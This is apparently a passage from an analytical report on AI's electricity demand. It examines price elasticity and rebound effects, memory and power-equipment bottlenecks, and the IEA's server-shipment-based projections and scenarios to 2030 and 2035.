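Several studies have estimated how buyers respond to prices, but none measured how AI's total electricity use responds. Demirer and colleagues used daily price differences between companies that host the same model and found elasticities just above one. They conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely across the whole market. When one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model, so total demand must respond less than demand for a single host.

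*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, collects estimates for cloud computing and notes that none isolates the matrix arithmetic central to AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a result at the high end and presents it as validation of the Jevons paradox. But that result comes from a simulated market, so it reflects the model's assumptions rather than the behaviour of real buyers.

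| Evidence | Elasticity | Total energy after a tenfold efficiency gain (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across models on OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05–0.07 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Cloud computing, spot and on-demand (*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*) | About 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cloud virtual machines (*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*) | 0.63–0.94 | 0.4–0.9 |
| One model at one host (Demirer and colleagues) | Just above 1 | Slightly above 1 |
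| Amazon's cloud in 2013 (*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Simulated AI market (*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*) | 1.42 | 2.6 |

The lowest estimate is almost certainly too low. Aubakirova and colleagues compared the prices and total use of different models, but expensive models tend to be better, which hides the effect of price. They say they did not try to test for a Jevons effect.

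Most of the other values are for short periods. Companies need time to build products around cheaper AI, so the long-run response is probably larger. Jevons was describing changes over decades.

A price cut in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to separate new demand from switching. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's prices fell by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a model for fast, high-volume work, and by 20% for the more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra during a discount from 27 July to 14 August.

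If the discounts matched the cuts that AWS describes, the implied price elasticities are 1.6 for Luna and 7.7 for Terra. Total demand for AI cannot plausibly have an elasticity of 7.7, so either the discount on OpenRouter was deeper or most of the increase came from customers switching from other models. OpenRouter found that most of the market share these models gained came from other companies' models. Customers who switched from a larger model to Luna may even have reduced their electricity use. Nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using one, but this doesn't show whether they did more work with AI overall.

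People can also spend the savings on better models instead of more tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for 2023's best level of capability had fallen about 1,000-fold, yet the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. That pattern may have weakened in 2026. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models.

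Part of the shift towards agents comes from more capable models rather than a rebound from greater efficiency. Developers use coding agents largely because models have become good enough to do the work, and they might have adopted these agents even if energy per token had not changed. The IEA groups lower costs and greater capability together when it describes the Jevons paradox. Separating the two matters for forecasts because only the effect of lower costs depends on efficiency.

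### Limits from price and chip supply

Better energy efficiency does not lower AI prices in proportion, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computing equipment, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US household price that Bahi's calculator uses, a kilowatt of capacity running non-stop for five years would use about $7,400 of electricity. If the equipment also lasted five years, electricity would make up 13–16% of the combined capital and electricity cost.

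The size of any rebound therefore depends on where the saving comes from. A chip that does the same work with half the power lowers the cost of a task only slightly. Software that lets a chip serve twice as many users halves both the energy and the equipment cost of each task, so prices can fall much further. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* describes such gains, including a 20% cut in the cost of serving the model, and says the new prices make high-volume work economical at a much greater scale. The 20% saving is far smaller than Luna's 80% price cut, so other savings or a lower profit margin must explain the rest.

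Prices for the most capable models have been rising. In *There's not enough AI*, the venture capitalist Tunguz notes that the price of output from Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Tunguz argues that total use can keep growing if cheaper models take on the work that customers can no longer afford to give to the best ones. The rebound would then come mostly from models that probably use less energy per task.

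Chip supply sets a firmer limit. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' worth to around three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts estimate that until then, memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year.

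Companies that cannot get enough chips have to raise prices, limit use or serve more tasks with the chips they have. During a shortage, efficiency gains let them run more tasks but don't necessarily change how much electricity they use, because the chips stay busy either way. The shortage also limits how quickly the mix can shift towards heavy tasks. Supplying a billion people with ten agentic tasks a day, at Bahi's figure of 63 GW, would take more than two years of the world's maximum output of AI servers, even if those servers did nothing else and ran at full power around the clock.

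## Do the IEA's demand projections depend on energy per task?

The IEA's demand projections don't depend directly on energy per task. The agency projects data centres' electricity use by estimating how many servers companies will install and how much power those servers will draw. Energy per task affects the result only if it changes how many servers companies buy or how hard the servers work. Until 2030, shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections limit both effects. After that, the mix of tasks matters much more, and the agency's four cases for the future diverge.

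### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The model starts with shipments of servers, which are the main users of electricity in a data centre. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), a set of slides from February 2025, outlines the steps. Shipments determine the stock of installed equipment. The modellers use scientific literature and industry data to estimate how heavily operators use that stock, which gives the electricity used for computing. They then add cooling and other auxiliary equipment. In simplified form:

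Electricity (TWh a year) = installed servers (GW) × average load × 8.76 × PUE

The average load is the servers' average power draw over the year as a share of their rated maximum. The factor of 8.76 converts a gigawatt drawn all year to terawatt-hours. The formula does not include energy per task.

The figures for future shipments come from the IT industry's projections for the next five years. In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, companies are adding around 20 GW of servers with accelerators a year by 2030. With a PUE of 1.2, the servers added in one such year would use 147 TWh annually at an average load of 70%, or 105 TWh at 50%.

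The lower load fits the IEA's totals better. Accelerator shipments in 2030 are 2.2 times those of 2025, so if the power of each accelerator stayed the same, companies added about 9 GW in 2025. A steady rise from 9 to 20 GW a year would add about 75 GW over five years. At 70% load, those servers would use 550 TWh a year, but the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to increase their annual use by only 310 TWh. Server retirements and delays in getting power could explain part of the gap, and a lower average load could explain the rest.

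An average load near 50% would not be unusual. A server with eight H100s draws about 70% of its peak power when working and 25% when idle, so a server that works 60% of the time averages 52% of its peak.

Energy per task can also enter here. Suppose better software halves the time each task takes, and the server gets no extra work. The server then works 30% of the time, and its average load falls from 52% to about 39%. Its electricity use falls by only 26%, because it still draws power while idle. If new tasks fill the free time, its electricity use does not fall at all.

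The IEA says its projections include substantial efficiency improvements. In a shipment-based model, these have to appear as fewer servers, less power per server, a lower load or less cooling. Readers therefore cannot tell from the projected total how much energy the agency expects an answer or an agentic task to use in 2030.

### The Base Case

| | 2025 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres (TWh) | 485 | 950 | 2.0-fold |
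| AI-focused data centres (TWh) | 155 | 465 | 3.0-fold |
| Other data centres (TWh) | 330 | 485 | 1.5-fold |
| Accelerators shipped in the year (2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2-fold |

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres can triple while yearly server shipments only slightly more than double, because each year's new servers add to those already running. Newer accelerators may also each draw more power. About a third of the total growth in electricity use comes from data centres that do not focus on AI, where energy per AI task has little effect.

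Data centres would account for around 3% of the world's electricity demand by 2030, up from slightly more than 1.5% in 2025, and for a little under 10% of the growth in demand over the period.

The Base Case already assumes that growth in AI's electricity use will slow sharply. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the Base Case has their use tripling in five years, which is growth of about 25% a year. Five more years of 50% annual growth would take their use to nearly 1,200 TWh, more than the Base Case projects for all data centres.

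Data centres' total electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, or about 70 TWh, which the IEA says was in line with its projections. This agreement is a weak test of the model because the 2025 total is an estimate, made before the largest cloud companies had reported their consumption for that year. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before, and the IEA had to derive Amazon's share from data on water use.

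### Four cases for the future

The IEA introduced its four cases in 2025 and kept them in the April 2026 report. Its descriptions of the cases do not give shares for chat, reasoning or agents, so the usage-mix column below is partly an interpretation. The values for 2035 come from the 2025 report.

| Case | Main assumptions | Where the usage mix enters | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply chains continue | Agents and other heavy uses spread, and expected server orders reflect this | About 1,200 |
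| Lift-Off | AI adoption is stronger and supply bottlenecks ease | People run more tasks, and more servers are available for heavy ones | About 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | Demand for AI and digital services matches the Base Case | The tasks are the same, but smaller and better models do them, some on users' own devices | About 970 |
| Headwinds | Adoption is slower, AI earns too little, and local opposition or power shortages delay projects | People run fewer tasks, and heavy uses spread more slowly | About 700 |

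High Efficiency is the only case that differs from the Base Case mainly in energy per task, and it lowers the 2035 total by about a fifth. That is small compared with the uncertainty about how much energy individual tasks use. One extra year of fourfold improvement would cut the energy for a fixed set of tasks by 75%. Moving work to phones and laptops also shifts some electricity use out of data centres instead of eliminating it.

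The Headwinds and Lift-Off projections differ by about 1,000 TWh, twice the electricity all data centres used in 2025. Most of that difference depends on how much people use AI and how fast companies can build data centres, not on the efficiency of each task.

### Why the cases stay close until 2030

In the 2025 report, electricity use in the Lift-Off Case tripled by 2030. The IEA now puts that case closer to the Base Case in the near term, because companies could not get enough equipment to build much faster.

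Memory for AI chips is the tightest constraint. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and are likely to have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. This limits new AI servers to about 25 GW a year, roughly what the Base Case already requires, which leaves little room for a faster build-out.

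Power takes even longer to arrange. Delivery takes two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Some developers plan to avoid the grid by generating their own electricity from gas, but orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so these developers have to wait for turbines instead. They also need 30–70% more generating capacity than their load to keep the supply reliable. The IEA expects onsite gas plants to supply 15–27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

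The queue of large customers waiting to connect to Texas's main grid, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The highest demand the grid has ever met is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, and the IEA warns against using such queues to forecast demand. Local opposition stops some projects, and in the second quarter of 2025 it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion.

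The Headwinds and High Efficiency cases stay close to the Base Case at first because of orders already placed. Leading cloud companies and firms that rent out AI computing plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The two cases therefore fall below the Base Case somewhat later than in the IEA's 2025 projections.

After 2030, new memory factories, turbines and power lines could allow much faster growth. By then, companies will also have had time to cut their orders if customers do not want the services. The industry's five-year shipment projections end around 2030, so the modellers must then rely more on assumptions about AI use and efficiency. The IEA thinks energy-intensive uses could raise demand further after 2030, and it may add a case higher than Lift-Off.

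### What would fill 465 TWh?

We can also work backwards from the projected electricity to the number of tasks. The table shows the number of tasks per person per day, found by dividing the 465 TWh by the energy of one task, 365 days and eight billion people. The agent value is the IEA's 50 Wh, doubled to cover the rest of the data centre. The values for reasoning and video are Bahi's.

| If all 465 TWh went to | Energy per task (Wh) | Tasks per day | Tasks per person per day |
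|---|---|---|---|
| Short text queries | 0.34 | 3.7 trillion | 470 |
| Long reasoning answers | 4.7 | 270 billion | 34 |
| Agentic tasks | 100 | 13 billion | 1.6 |
| Short video clips | 124 | 10 billion | 1.3 |

Nobody sends 470 text queries a day, so chat alone cannot justify the planned data centres. One or two agentic tasks per person a day is more believable, but would still be a huge increase. Actual volumes could be lower, because research, training and recommendation systems would also use some of the electricity.

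As each task uses less energy, more tasks are needed to keep the servers busy. If energy per task fell fourfold a year until 2030, each task would use about a thousandth as much as now, and it would take 13 trillion agentic tasks a day, or 1,600 per person, to use 465 TWh a year. Unless efficiency gains slow, tasks become far larger, or much of the capacity serves other purposes, companies will probably buy fewer servers than the Base Case assumes.

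The planned investment also suggests that demand will come from paid work. The IEA's projection implies spending $3.9 trillion on data centres between 2026 and 2030. Spread over five years of use, that is $780 billion a year, or about 17 cents for each of 13 billion agentic tasks a day. This figure excludes electricity, staff, research and profit, but includes data centres that do not focus on AI. Customers already pay more than 17 cents. Couch calculated that his coding agent used 75 Wh per dollar, so a 100 Wh task costs about $1.33. Investors need businesses to delegate a great deal of work to agents and keep paying for it, but they do not need every person on Earth to use one.

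### What happens if the demand does not come

Investors had become more cautious by early 2026. According to the IEA, the stock-market value of the largest cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025 and then stagnated. Newer firms that rent out AI computing lost almost all their gains. The big companies will spend nearly all the cash they generate in 2026 on investment, so they increasingly depend on lenders.

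If revenue is lower than expected, companies can cancel future server orders within a year or two, but they will probably keep running the servers they have already bought. Electricity use would then keep growing, but more slowly. Even in the Headwinds Case, data centres use about 700 TWh in 2035, well above the 485 TWh they used in 2025.

Utilities would find it harder to adjust. Developers often request larger grid connections than their data centres need at first, then add servers over several years. A utility that builds power plants and lines for the full request might have to recover the cost from its other customers. Some grid operators now ask developers for larger upfront payments, which makes it more expensive to reserve capacity for servers that may never arrive.

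### The November 2026 update

The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts the new projection for data-centre demand at roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, about 5% above April's Base Case.

The increase may reflect a difference between scenarios rather than a change in the agency's view of AI. The new figure belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario, which Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes as including policies that governments have firmly developed, even if not yet in force. Trends in AI, investment and supply chains define the Base Case instead. Rounding could also account for part of the 50 TWh difference. Evans reports that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the energy crisis that followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

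The constraints have not changed much either. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency still sees strain on grids and equipment supply chains. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts investment at $4 trillion, almost the same as April's $3.9 trillion, and reports 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. At 70% load, 50 GW would use about 307 TWh a year, nearly all the growth projected for AI-focused data centres in April's Base Case. Some sites may already be running and others may never be finished, but planners can track 93 sites much more easily than the number of AI tasks worldwide.

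### Outside projections and a warning from the past

Gartner's projection of 565 TWh for 2026 is close to the IEA's path, which would reach about 555 TWh that year if demand grew at a constant rate from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. But Gartner also tracks server sales, so the two organisations could make the same mistakes, and agreement about one year is weak evidence for the 2030 projection.

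A Bank of America forecast suggests that the IEA's figure could be too low. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports that the bank expects data-centre spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028. If these are yearly amounts and spending grows steadily, the three years add up to about $4.5 trillion, more than the IEA's investment figure for five years. But the bank may count more types of spending than the IEA does, and higher memory prices raise the cost of a server without raising its electricity use. If the extra money does buy more servers, they will need power that the IEA doubts grids can supply in time.

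The Microsoft researchers' warning about forecasts that ignore efficiency applies less to the IEA's figure for 2030, which is based on expected equipment shipments, than to its figures for 2035. Shipment forecasts can still be wrong, especially if chip makers and their customers are both too optimistic. For 2035, the modellers also have to judge how many tasks people will run, how much computing each will need and how efficiently servers will do them. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who publicly rebutted the 1999 forecast about the internet, was one of the reviewers of the IEA's April report.
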